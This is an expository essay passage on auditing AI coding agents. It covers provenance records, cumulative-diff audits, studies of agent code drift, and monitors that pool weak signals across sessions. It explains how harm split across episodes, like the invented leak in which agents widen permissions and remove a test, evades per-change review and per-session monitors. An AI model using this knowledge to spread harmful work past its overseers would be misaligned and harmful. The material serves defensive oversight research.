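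Recording a reason for every piece of code can take more space than the code itself. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores the failed test and the model's explanation of the failure for every piece of code it repairs. The history was 557 percent of the size of the code with Gemini 2.0 Flash, because that model wrote long diagnoses, and 22 to 28 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old. The tasks were small single-file Python programs, so even at 557 percent the database averaged only 46.8 kilobytes. Incomplete coverage is a greater limitation than size. In the Gemini runs, only 20.7 percent of the code pieces had any history, because the rest had not changed since the first draft. An auditor cannot learn from the history why the unchanged pieces were written. Some recorded reasons were also wrong, because the model had written a test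 that expected an incorrect answer.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict policy from Idaho National Laboratory, which works under nuclear quality rules. Every commit must state how far an AI was involved and have a readable session log in the repository, and contributions that lack these are rejected. The team has so far tried the policy on two test cases for a program that simulates how tritium moves through materials. It is unknown whether the policy would work with a hundred agent changes a week.

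The law requires less than this. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU product rules. Kainan and Hershman note that the duties concern a high-risk system in operation and don't automatically extend to the tool that wrote another product's code. On that reading, most coding agents' transcripts would fall outside the duties.

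### Where attribution breaks

Ordinary development work often obscures which episode wrote a line of code. In the simplest case, a program re-indents a file and *git blame* then names the formatting commit as the last to touch each line, which hides the original author. Tracybot handles this by comparing the old and new text using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. If the score is above 0.75, the line keeps its earlier attribution.

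That rule is a problem for security audits because a small edit can change what the code does. Suppose a developer replaces one word in the middle of a block of twenty, which might mean changing "totals" to "records". Of the original sequences, 19 of the 20 single words still match, as do 17 of 19 pairs, 15 of 18 triples and 13 of 17 sequences of four. BLEU combines these four shares into a score of about 0.86, so the block still counts as the agent's work. A company could raise the threshold, but then routine renaming and formatting would again stop code the agent wrote from counting as its work.

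Code that both an agent and a person have edited doesn't fit a simple label either. Agent Trace has a "mixed" category for it, as well as an "unknown" category. Survey participants in Albu and colleagues' study found a choice between "human" and "agent" too crude and asked for a layered view of who had done what. An auditor needs those layers too, because a "mixed" label doesn't show whose edit added the network call.

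Shared accounts also make it hard to tell a developer's work from an agent's. In Kainan and Hershman's examples, an agent working alone runs under ada@myorg.com, the same identity the developer Ada uses when she works alongside it. A search by account would return her work mixed with that of every agent she started. The session number and the lack of a reviewer would distinguish the agents' work from hers if every commit had a record, but giving each agent its own account would be simpler.

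Code also moves between files. Git can follow a renamed file, but it often loses track when somebody moves only part of a file into a new one, which was the usual way of reorganizing code in Leith's project. Leith's tracing tool first looks for the same text in the old file and then, if that text isn't distinctive enough, for the function around it. The second step reduced the share of code blocks without a known origin from 11.4 to 0.4 percent (elsewhere the paper gives 1.9 percent). When two functions share a name, the tool reports the origin as unresolved, which an auditor should prefer to a guess. The tool can trace code only within one repository. If a developer pastes code from another repository or a chat window, there is no earlier version to find, and Tracybot records only code from the agents it supports.

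Finally, developers often rewrite their commits before merging them. This gives each commit a new hash, so any signed statement about the old commit no longer matches. Kainan and Hershman avoid the problem by signing statements only about the commit that reaches the main branch. Tracybot attaches a new note to the rewritten commit, and Agent Trace leaves the solution to implementers.

### Distrusting an author: the Linux kernel in 2021

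Even plain authorship records are useful when an author loses reviewers' trust, because reviewers can use them to find the author's other work and recheck it. In April 2021, Linux kernel maintainers stopped trusting contributions from the University of Minnesota, where researchers had submitted deliberately flawed patches to study whether reviewers would catch them. The maintainers no longer knew whether the university's earlier contributions were safe, so they decided to review all of them again.

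The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board published the results in May 2021. Reviewers examined 435 commits and found 349 of them correct. Another 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and later commits had already fixed 25 more. Twelve no longer mattered because the surrounding code had changed, nine were older than the research group, and one was removed at its author's request. Because every commit carried its author's name and email address, the maintainers had to read only these 435 of the more than one million commits in the kernel's history by then.

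The researchers, however, had submitted the deliberately flawed patches under invented names with outside email addresses, so a search for the university would not have found them. The researchers had to disclose which patches were flawed. According to the board, kernel developers had rejected or ignored the invalid ones at the time. An auditor who relies on authorship records can miss work in the same way wherever people can choose the name they work under.

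A company that loses trust in an agent faces a harder version of this search. If one family of models wrote 80 percent of the company's code, as Anthropic reports for its own, a list of everything those models wrote covers most of the codebase. The search becomes manageable only if the records include narrower fields, such as the exact model version, the compromised tool, or the document with the planted instructions.

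### Tying the package to the source: xz in 2024

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine had become slightly slower, and traced the delay to a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. The case matters to auditors because the released packages contained a build script that was not in the public source repository in that form. The script activated material hidden in files that the repository presented as compressed test data.

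A reviewer of the repository would not have seen the altered script, and the test files would have looked like the damaged samples that any compression library needs. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the script, but packages of this type routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference would not have seemed suspicious. Checking the signature would not have helped either, because it was genuine and belonged to a co-maintainer who had spent about two years earning trust under the name Jia Tan.

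A SLSA-style build attestation addresses the gap between the repository and the released package. An automated system that the maintainer doesn't control builds the package from a named commit and signs a statement identifying that commit, and users refuse packages that lack one. Anyone who wants to alter the build script then has to do it in the repository, where others can see the change. Agent-written software needs the same attestation, because a signed link from an episode to a commit is of little use if customers install a package built from something else.

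The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. An auditor retracing two years of contributions would find little in logs kept only that long.

An attestation would not have exposed the hidden test data, because those files were in the repository, each with a commit, a date and an author. They stayed there for about five weeks, until someone investigated a slow login.

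## The case for reviewing accumulated changes against an audited baseline

Accumulated-change review doesn't require an auditor to start with a suspicion, whereas provenance records are most useful when the auditor already has one to follow up. Its supporters argue that an auditor should compare the current codebase with the last audited version and judge all the changes together. That judgment doesn't depend on whether the code reached its present state through a hundred small changes or a single large one.

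### From baseline to verdict

An audit of this kind has five steps.

1. The auditor fixes two versions, the audited baseline and the present version. Agents keep merging while she reads, and anything they merge after she starts belongs to the next audit.
2. She computes the cumulative diff. The command *git diff* compares the files of any two versions directly and ignores the commits in between, so a line that agents changed five times appears once, in its final form.
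3. She regroups the diff. Instead of following the commits, she sorts it by component and then by what the code may now do that it could not do at the baseline. That covers new permissions, new network destinations, new outside packages and tests that have disappeared.
4. She compares each new ability with the stated purposes of the changes behind it, and asks whether any task needed it and needed that much of it.
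5. She accepts the present version as the new baseline or rejects it. Rejection undoes nothing, because the code is probably already running. The old baseline stays in force until someone has repaired the fault and an audit has covered the repair.

Regrouping the changes is the hard part. A program can list permissions and packages from configuration files and compare test names in the two versions. Network destinations are harder to list because code can build an address while it runs.

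Grouping the remaining lines by purpose takes judgment. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grouped commits from the histories of open-source projects to build test tasks. It found single commits too small a unit, because many are trivial, and whole releases too large, because each combines hundreds of interdependent commits. In its tool, DeepCommit, a language model picks out the commits that start a new theme, gathers related commits around each, and works out which groups depend on which. Compared with a human grouping of one release of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, DeepCommit drew similar boundaries where the structure of the code was clear, but it tended to split groups whose commits spanned several modules and were related only by purpose.

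That weakness matters to an auditor because a tool that follows code structure could easily put a permission, a network call and a test in three separate groups. DeepCommit also discards commits that touch only files outside the source code, such as build settings. That is sensible for making test tasks, but companies often keep permissions in such files.

### Changes 12, 47 and 83 in one view

Suppose an audit accepted the sales-report service just before change 1, and the next audit starts after change 100. Later changes have overwritten some of the earlier ones, so the cumulative diff has perhaps 17,000 lines instead of 20,000. Most of those lines affect how the service works, not what it is permitted to do. The lines that affect what the reporting job is permitted to do fit in a small table.

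| The reporting job | At the baseline | Now | From change |
|---|---|---|---|
| can read | sales totals | full customer records | 12 |
| can send data to | internal addresses | also an outside error tracker | 47 |
| depends on | standard packages | also the error tracker's package | 47 |
| has its output checked for customer details | yes | no | 83 |

These rows show the auditor that the job can now send customer records outside the company, even if she isn't looking for a leak.

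The auditor then compares each change with its stated reason. Change 12 needed one missing field, not whole records. Change 47 needed to send an error message, not the job's entire output. The unreliable test could have been repaired instead of removed. Each change did more than its stated purpose required, so she rejects the version and asks for three narrower changes.

The table works only because it has the right rows. If the job had written customer records to a log file that an outside contractor can read, no row would show it, and she would have to find the problem in the 17,000 lines.

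### Drift in experiments

The leak is invented, but three experiments published in 2026 measured the drift that occurs when real agents keep building on their own code. In other 2026 experiments, reviewers who looked at one change at a time had more trouble catching harm that was deliberately introduced gradually.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. An agent writes a program from scratch in the first stage. At each later stage, it gets a new requirement and its own earlier files, but not the conversation that produced them. In one problem, it must build a search tool for Python code, then add support for two more languages, then add search by code structure, and so on. The agent never sees the tests. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of the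 stages. Tests from earlier stages count again later, so one early mistake can make the agent fail every stage that follows.

The team also measured the shape of the code. *Cyclomatic complexity* is the number of independent paths through a function, so every added branch increases it. Orlanski and colleagues give each function a weight:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

*Structural erosion* is the share of the program's mass in functions with a complexity above 10. In one run, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines with a complexity of 13 to 240 lines with a complexity of 92, which raised its mass from about 80 to about 1,425. Its complexity rose at each of the eight stages, partly because the agent repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command options.

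Erosion rose in 77 percent of all runs. *Verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5 percent. The team also sampled the histories of 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion in those projects averaged 0.34, against 0.68 in the agents' code, and it rose in 53 percent of them. It increased by 0.026 per benchmark stage for agents and by 0.005 between sampled commits for the median project, although these intervals represent different amounts of work. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered average erosion by 34 to 58 percent in three GPT models, but quality still declined over the run in two of them.

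It is less clear that the erosion did any harm. Its correlation was −0.018 with the pass rate at the next stage, practically zero, and 0.167 with the cost of that stage, so eroded code was slightly more expensive to extend and hardly more likely to fail. The experiment didn't measure how much longer a human auditor needs for a 240-line function than for a 38-line one.

Deng and colleagues found a more damaging kind of accumulation. Their agents worked on 98 tasks from seven open-source projects, either separately, starting each task from the developers' code, or in sequence, building on their own earlier code. The score combines the share of required new tests that pass with the share of improvements among the test results the agent changed. Leading models scored above 80 percent on separate tasks, but the best result in sequence, from Claude Opus 4.6, was 38 percent. The agents kept adding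 features at a steady rate while the breakages they caused accumulated. Part of the drop comes from counting the same mistakes repeatedly, because an unrepaired breakage can count against many later tasks.

Later tasks may also be harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, controlled for this by running every later task twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. They tested five coding systems and two models on 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code. When all the earlier tests had to pass as well, success fell from 33.6 to 19.6 percent.

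Nearly all of that loss came from faults already present when the task began. In 68 percent of cases, the code the agent inherited from its own previous work already failed earlier tests, and only 1.9 percent of those cases ended with all tests passing. When the inherited code passed the earlier tests, agents succeeded about as often as when they started from the developers' code (56.6 versus 54.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance).

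Pan and colleagues conclude that companies should keep the tests from earlier tasks, run them after every agent change, and skip reviewing agents' code for style or structural drift. This counts against reading cumulative diffs for untidiness. But the sequences were short, and the developers' version of a typical change had only 17 lines, so a function had little room to grow as one did in Orlanski and colleagues' run. The agents also couldn't see the tests they were breaking. A company that runs all its tests before each merge would stop many of these failures.

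The advice also assumes that the tests still exist. After change 83, the company could run every remaining test and all would pass, so the list of tests removed since the baseline is among the most valuable parts of the cumulative diff. The three experiments are good evidence that damage builds up, but none had anyone review such a diff, so they don't show how much of the damage this method would find.

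### What the net difference leaves out

A cumulative diff omits anything that agents added and later removed. Suppose change 30 opened the customer database to everyone on the company's network, and change 60 closed it again. The diff would show neither change, but any employee could have copied the records in between, and the company would want to know whether someone did. A program can cover part of this gap by checking each commit and listing every permission change that is missing from the cumulative diff.

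The cumulative diff also omits the order of events, which could matter in the running example. If the test that change 83 removed had always been unreliable, removing it was careless. If it began to fail only after change 12, the failures may have been correct, because the job really was sometimes putting customer details in its output. The cumulative diff is the same in both cases, so the auditor has to check the test results to see when the failures started.

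Each commit carries the reasons for its changes, so regrouping the diff separates the code from its explanation. *Git blame* finds the latest commit that changed a line, but that commit may have more than one purpose. In Leith's project, 14 of the 210 commits combined several different changes. The auditor therefore needs the commit history, and ideally the provenance records, open beside the diff for the fourth step.

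### How often to audit

Frequent audits keep the diffs small and let auditors find faults sooner, but they can also split the parts of an accumulated fault across several diffs. If audits took place every 40 changes, change 12 would be in the first cumulative diff, change 47 in the second and change 83 in the third. Each auditor would be nearly as badly placed to find the fault as the original reviewers were.

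The first and last parts of the leak are 71 changes apart. In general, if the parts of a fault span *d* changes and an audit takes place every *n* changes from an arbitrary starting point, the chance that all the parts land in the same diff is

P = 1 − d/n

as long as *n* is at least *d*. With an audit every 100 changes, that is only 29 percent. The auditor in the example was lucky that her baseline came just before change 1. With an audit every 200 changes the chance is about 65 percent, but a finished leak then waits for another 100 changes on average before an audit even begins.

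The diff also becomes very long. Two hundred changes of 200 lines each make up to 40,000 lines, and the total may not shrink much when later changes overwrite earlier ones. Of the 1,848 code blocks in the finished program that Leith traced, 400 had changed once or twice since Claude first wrote them, and few had changed more often. That count excludes blocks Claude deleted. DeepCommit handles release ranges of up to roughly 30,000 changed lines, but beyond that it often fails to build a working test environment for the groups.

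A company can avoid part of this trade-off by keeping its old baselines. Every 50 changes, an auditor could compare the present version with the one from 200 changes earlier. The last part of the leak would then go unaudited for at most 50 changes, and the diff would always reach back far enough to include the other two parts. But every change would go through four audits, a serious drawback where reading time is already short. To reduce the reading, the auditor could compromise by reading the full diff only back to the latest baseline and comparing only the table of abilities with the older one.

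### Faults inside the baseline

A diff shows only what differs between two versions, so a fault present in both never appears in it. Suppose an audit after change 50 had reasonably accepted the wider permission and the network call because a test still guarded the output. Both would then have become part of the baseline, and the auditor after change 100 would have seen only the removal of an unreliable test. The same happens if the first auditor overlooks something. A cumulative audit can catch a fault that a reviewer missed in a single change, but once an audit has accepted the fault, later audits from that baseline cannot catch it. People are also less likely to doubt code that somebody has vouched for.

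Passing tests are not enough to justify accepting a baseline. In one case from Pan and colleagues, an agent had to make a scheduling program run under Python 3, which lacks some names that the old code used. The developers had defined those names once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that its task needed. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code relied on the shared definitions, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version in the third task, which was unrelated to those definitions. An audit that relied on tests would have accepted the agent's version after either of the first two tasks.

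Agents may also copy faults from the baseline. In another of Pan and colleagues' cases, an agent had written a function that split text into lines incorrectly. When its next task called for similar behavior elsewhere, the agent read its earlier code, repeated the error, and failed. An auditor would see the second copy in her diff, but it would match code that an earlier audit had approved.

A company that adopts this method has no audited version to use as its first baseline. It can either inspect the whole codebase once to create one, or start from a version that nobody has examined and accept that its reviews will miss older faults.

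### Twenty dollars a year

Accountants have dealt with a similar problem. A company may find an error in its books that is too small to matter this year and leave it alone, then do the same next year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the financial reports of listed companies, and the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) tells companies how to measure errors that build up in this way. (The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a rule of the Commission itself.)

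In its example, a company overstates its expenses by $20 a year for five years. Each year's excess stays on the balance sheet, the statement of what the company owns and owes, as a debt that doesn't exist, so by the fifth year the false debt is $100. Companies were using two methods to measure such an error.

- Under the *rollover* method, the error is the amount that arose in this year's income statement, which is $20.
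- Under the *iron curtain* method, the error is the amount that stands on the balance sheet at the end of the year, whenever it arose, which is $100.

With the rollover method, a company can dismiss a $20 error every year while the false debt grows without limit. Eventually the debt is so large that removing it all at once would seriously distort that year's profit. The SEC's staff knew of companies that had then concluded that the false amount should stay on the books forever. Something similar can happen with a broad permission, once so much code relies on it that nobody wants to remove it.

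The iron curtain method has the opposite weakness. Suppose the company removes the whole $100 in year five. The balance sheet is now right, so under this method no error remains. But $80 of the correction belongs to the four earlier years, so this year's expenses are $80 too low. The staff therefore expect companies to measure every error both ways and to correct their statements if either result is *material*, meaning large enough to influence a reasonable reader. *Accounting changes and error corrections* (2023), a guide from the large accounting firm EY, still has a section on each method.

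Per-change review resembles the rollover method, since the reviewer considers only what the latest change adds. A cumulative diff resembles the iron curtain method, since it shows everything that has changed since the baseline. But each time an auditor moves the baseline past a small fault, later diffs leave that fault out, and such faults can build up as the company's $20 did. To prevent this, the auditor can list the faults that earlier audits tolerated and judge their total at each audit, or occasionally compare against an older baseline.

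The weakness of the iron curtain also has a counterpart in code, which is a reason to keep per-change review. If an agent narrows the reporting job's permission back to sales totals, the code matches the old baseline again and the cumulative diff shows no change. But code that came to depend on the wider permission may break as soon as the permission is narrowed, and the reviewer of that one change is best placed to prevent this.

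### Where code stops behaving like money

The bulletin covers errors a company has already identified. In its example, someone knows about the $20 error each year and decides to let it pass. The reviewers of changes 12, 47 and 83 had no error to record, so a list of tolerated faults would have been empty when the leak opened. A code auditor has to find the problem as well as measure it.

Accounting errors can also be added together because they are measured in dollars, so five errors of $20 make $100 whatever else is in the accounts. The risk from changes 12, 47 and 83 comes from their combination, and another hundred changes of the same length might add no risk. The number of lines in a cumulative diff is therefore a poor measure of how far a codebase has moved in ways that matter to an auditor, and there is no agreed threshold for code equivalent to materiality in financial audits.

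Accounting errors can also offset each other. When companies first applied the bulletin, a surprising number increased their retained earnings (profits kept from past years), according to an analyst cited by Compliance Week. AAO Weblog (2007) gives the example of H.B. Fuller, an adhesives maker, whose net correction of only $351,000 consisted of several separate adjustments. Such offsetting does reduce the error in a company's total, but closing one security hole in code does not make up for opening another. Even for accounting errors, the SEC's staff required companies that made a one-time correction to their opening balances to disclose each error separately, not just the net figure, and to explain when and how each one arose.

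The comparison with money works best for gradual decay. An increase in erosion of 0.026 per stage is too small to justify rejecting any single change, but over seven stages it adds up to about 0.18. An auditor can see this by comparing current erosion with erosion at the baseline.

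## The case for combining weak signals across logs

A cumulative diff covers only changes to the code, so an auditor needs the logs to discover that 1,000 instances have together read 10,000 customer records. Supporters of log pooling argue that evidence too weak to act on in one transcript can be decisive when combined with evidence from related transcripts. They also hope to catch an aim split across episodes before the last part is merged.

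### Adding up faint evidence

Suppose that one group of related episodes in 100,000 serves a hidden harmful aim. Before looking at any logs, an auditor should put the odds that a given group is harmful at about 1 to 100,000. A monitor then flags one episode in which the agent opened a file its task didn't call for. Say this happens in 30 percent of harmful episodes and 10 percent of harmless ones. Because it is three times as common in harmful episodes, it triples the odds to 3 to 100,000, which is still too low to act on.

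Statisticians call the factor of three a *likelihood ratio* (LR). If several signals are independent, their ratios multiply:

odds after = odds before × LR(1) × LR(2) × … × LR(n)

Ten signals of this strength multiply the odds of harm by 59,049, which still leaves harm less likely than not. An eleventh raises the factor to 177,147 and the odds to about 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64 percent. An auditor who read only one of the eleven transcripts would have been right to let it pass.

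Pooling helps less with the leak in the sales report, which took only three episodes. Three signals that each triple the odds bring them to about 1 to 3,700. To reach even odds with three signals, each would have to be about 46 times as common in harmful work as in harmless work. Removing a test that checks for customer details might meet that threshold, but agents widen permissions every day in harmless work. Pooling therefore works best against harmful aims that leave many weak signals.

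The right threshold depends on the response and is not always even odds. Suspending someone's access requires far more certainty than having another model read three transcripts together, which may be worth a few cents even at odds of 1 to 3,700.

### Signals that repeat each other

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent within harmless groups and within harmful ones, meaning that one signal doesn't make the next more likely. If all eleven episodes started from the same ticket template, and the template told agents to open the file in question, the eleven flags are closer to one observation than to eleven. If only four flags are independent and the other seven repeat them, the factor is 81 and the odds of harm are about 1 to 1,200, which is a probability below 0.1 percent instead of 64 percent.

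The same false alarms are likely to recur across agents' logs. Many agents are copies of one model with the same standing instructions, and a single monitor usually scores them all, so if it flags a harmless behavior in one log, it will keep flagging that behavior in others.

With the percentages above, each episode without the signal multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If a group has 20 episodes and eleven show the signal, the nine without it reduce the odds to about 1 to 5. If the group has 100 episodes, eleven flags are roughly what harmless agents would produce, and the odds end up far lower than they started. The auditor therefore has to decide which transcripts belong together before she counts the flags, because anyone who searches a whole company's traffic for eleven flagged episodes will find them.

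### Why most alarms are false

When harm is rare, even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also flags 9,999 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. People tend to guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*.

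Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records are intrusive. A detector that catches all of them must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms are real. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector with the lower false-alarm rate catches 70 percent of the intrusive records instead of all of them, the share of real alarms drops only from 66 to 58 percent.

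False alarms also make people less likely to trust the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms were false.

Pooling logs can help because a rule that requires several signals at once goes off by chance less often than one that requires a single signal. But a company that pools logs also tests many more groups of episodes, and the number of groups grows much faster than the number of episodes.

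### Keeping a running total

Episodes arrive one after another, and an auditor would like to know as early as possible that something has changed. The *cumulative-sum test*, which factories have used since the 1950s to detect small shifts in a production process, keeps a running total of how far each new score exceeds what is normal:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the suspicion score of the latest episode and k is an allowance slightly above the harmless average. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, harmless episodes average 2, k is 3 and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 10. Harmless scores of 2, 1, 4 and 2 give totals of 0, 0, 1 and 0. If the next five episodes all score 5, the total climbs by 2 each time and reaches 10 at the fifth. A rule that reacts only to single scores of 8 or more would miss all five.

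*SafeDream* (2026) applies this test to the turns of a single conversation, where each turn's risk score is weak and noisy. The same sum can run over all the episodes of one account or repository. It can also run over a count, such as the number of customer records all agents read in total each day, which would be a simple way to notice the 10,000 lookups.

The test responds to a sustained shift, because harmless episodes pull the total back down. In the sales-report example, 34 harmless changes separate change 12 from change 47, and 35 more come before change 83, so the total would be back at zero before each later part of the leak.

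Textbook versions of these tests also assume that scores are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, considers this assumption unrealistic for deployed language models. People adapt to earlier answers, tools feed results back in, and model updates change behavior for everyone at once. Xie recommends treating the interactions as one dependent process and testing whether its behavior, given its past, has changed.

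*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test that controls false alarms without assuming that episodes are independent. The evaluator sets the highest rate of unsafe episodes she will accept, say 1 percent. The test keeps a running product that starts at 1. To detect a rise to 3 percent, it multiplies the product by 3 after every unsafe episode and by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, after every safe one. Over 100 episodes, the product shrinks if one is unsafe and grows almost fourfold if three are. (The published version averages many such products because nobody knows in advance how far the rate will rise.) If the alarm goes off only when the product reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however often the evaluator checks.

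That guarantee holds only if, as long as nothing is wrong, the chance that the next episode counts as unsafe never exceeds 1 percent, whatever came before it. If a database migration has a dozen agents handling customer records in one afternoon, and the monitor marks such work as unsafe, the condition fails. The evaluator can choose a reference rate high enough to cover days like that, but then the test takes much longer to detect real harm.

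### Which transcripts belong together

In the examples so far, the relevant transcripts were already grouped together. One way to avoid sorting them is to give a single model every log and ask it to look for threats. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this on two sets of 54 scenarios, one of which was harder because the attacks were less visible within any single session. The model's *recall*, the share of attacks it caught, fell by about half from the easier set to the harder one. The recall of a judge that read each session separately fell by about as much. The logs fitted easily into the model's context, so lack of space did not cause its drop. A reader that kept only the 50 highest-ranked fragments did better than both on each set. Azarafrooz works for a security company, tested one family of models with first-draft prompts, and presents the results as a rough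 first measurement.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) groups sessions by user account instead. Experts first break each kind of attack of concern into the components it needs. After every session, a language model marks yes or no for each component, depending on whether the session produced it. The account's record keeps a yes for every component that any of its sessions has produced, and the system flags the account once it has a set share of the components for some attack. Producing the same component again doesn't change the record, so repeated sessions can't inflate the evidence.

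The reported test figures are consistent with a test set of 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. If so, a detector that judged each session alone caught 75 of the harmful scenarios (44.6 percent). One that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions caught 121 (72.0 percent), and Magnet caught 126 (75.0 percent). Looking across sessions clearly made a large difference, but the two methods that did so differed by only five scenarios.

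Magnet raised false alarms on about six of the harmless scenarios, or 3.6 percent. In a test where half of the scenarios are harmful, about 95 percent of its alarms are correct. If one account in 100,000 were harmful, about one in 4,800 alarms would be correct.

The method could work on the sales report. An expert worried about leaks might list three components: access to customer records, a route out of the company and a missing check on the output. The system would then raise an alarm for any account whose episodes had produced all three. Because it records what the sessions produced rather than what anyone seemed to intend, it could also catch drift, which a monitor that adds up suspicion scores would miss because no session looks suspicious. But it finds only combinations that somebody has listed in advance, as Isak and Dressman acknowledge. Components also stay on the record permanently,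 so if a company runs all its coding agents under one account, that account will eventually be marked as having produced nearly all of them.

### A monitor that sorts requests as they arrive

Grouping by account fails when one person spreads a task over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for this case in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. It groups requests by content while users wait for an answer, and handles each request in six steps.

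1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with its own conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another program turns the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meaning.
3. The system compares the embedding with the center of each *cluster*, a group of similar earlier requests from any account. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
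4. Each cluster keeps a buffer of its suspicious transcripts, sorted by score. Identical copies count once.
5. The system adds up the highest scores in the buffer. It calls a second language model if the sum passes a threshold and enough of the transcripts score above a minimum. It also does so if the new request looks suspicious by itself, but not suspicious enough to refuse outright.
6. The second model reads the request beside the most suspicious earlier transcripts from the cluster and decides whether to allow it.

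Adding scores is loosely like multiplying likelihood ratios, because multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms. But the scores don't measure how much more common a request is in harmful work, and two transcripts that express the same thing in different words still count twice. The sum also ignores low-scoring transcripts, so a large harmless cluster can reach a high total because it has more chances to contain high scores. The second model has to correct for these problems. For example, it is instructed to treat repetition within one session as weaker evidence than agreement between sessions.

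The design keeps the cost per request low:

T = O(1) + O(d·M + M log M) + q·C

O(…) describes how fast the computation grows, ignoring constant factors. The first term is for the ordinary monitor, which needs about the same amount of computation regardless of earlier traffic. In the second term, d is the length of an embedding and M is the number of clusters, so d·M is the computation for comparing the request with every cluster center, and M log M is the computation for sorting the results. C is the compute used by a call to the second model, and q is 1 if the system makes that call and 0 otherwise.

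If a million earlier transcripts form 5,000 clusters, a new request needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Reclustering all the transcripts for each request would take about half a trillion comparisons. Because q is nearly always 0, about 99 percent of requests took almost no longer than with the ordinary monitor.

### What the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues simulated the traffic by splitting each of a set of cybersecurity exercises, which the test policy treated as forbidden, across accounts. They then randomly mixed the resulting conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones from public collections of agent and web-chat transcripts. They tested 50 such campaigns, each with five different samples of harmless traffic. Their comparison monitor reads one conversation at a time.

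| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | pooled | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | pooled | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | pooled, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | single conversation, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

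Both monitors use the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference comes from pooling. At the same false positive rate, pooling catches about 11 more of every 100 campaigns when harmless traffic is 100 times as large. At the same recall, it halves the number of harmless conversations refused. It also stops campaigns sooner. At the looser setting, the pooled monitor reacted after about 25 harmful turns in the slowest cases, compared with 37 for a single-conversation monitor that caught fewer campaigns.

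The single-conversation monitor still did surprisingly well. A campaign counts as caught once the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so each part of a campaign gives the monitor another chance to catch it.

Brown and colleagues write that the advantage of pooling narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the false positive rates differ between the two traffic levels. Even when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by about 100 to 1, the rate of harm was a thousand times that in the example with 1 to 100,000. Nobody has published results at rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

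A large company would find the false positives hard to manage. If a monitor wrongly stopped 1.47 percent of ten million episodes over five months, it would wrongly stop nearly 1,000 a day, compared with about seven moderate-severity alerts a day from OpenAI's transcript monitor. A company could choose stricter thresholds than any in the table, but it would miss more campaigns.

The paper concludes that the method helps but does not solve the problem. It works when the parts of a campaign are similar enough to land in the same cluster and the defender can keep harmless traffic from swamping them. The permission, the network call and the removed test have little text in common, so a monitor that groups by content might well put them in three different clusters.

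### Thirty targets and ten days

Investigators have combined evidence across episodes in at least one serious case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided the operation into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

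The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators worked out how far the operation reached, banned accounts as they identified them and notified affected organizations. They used Claude extensively to analyze the data. Anthropic does not explain how the investigators connected sessions, though Brown and colleagues describe the work as stitching evidence together across them.

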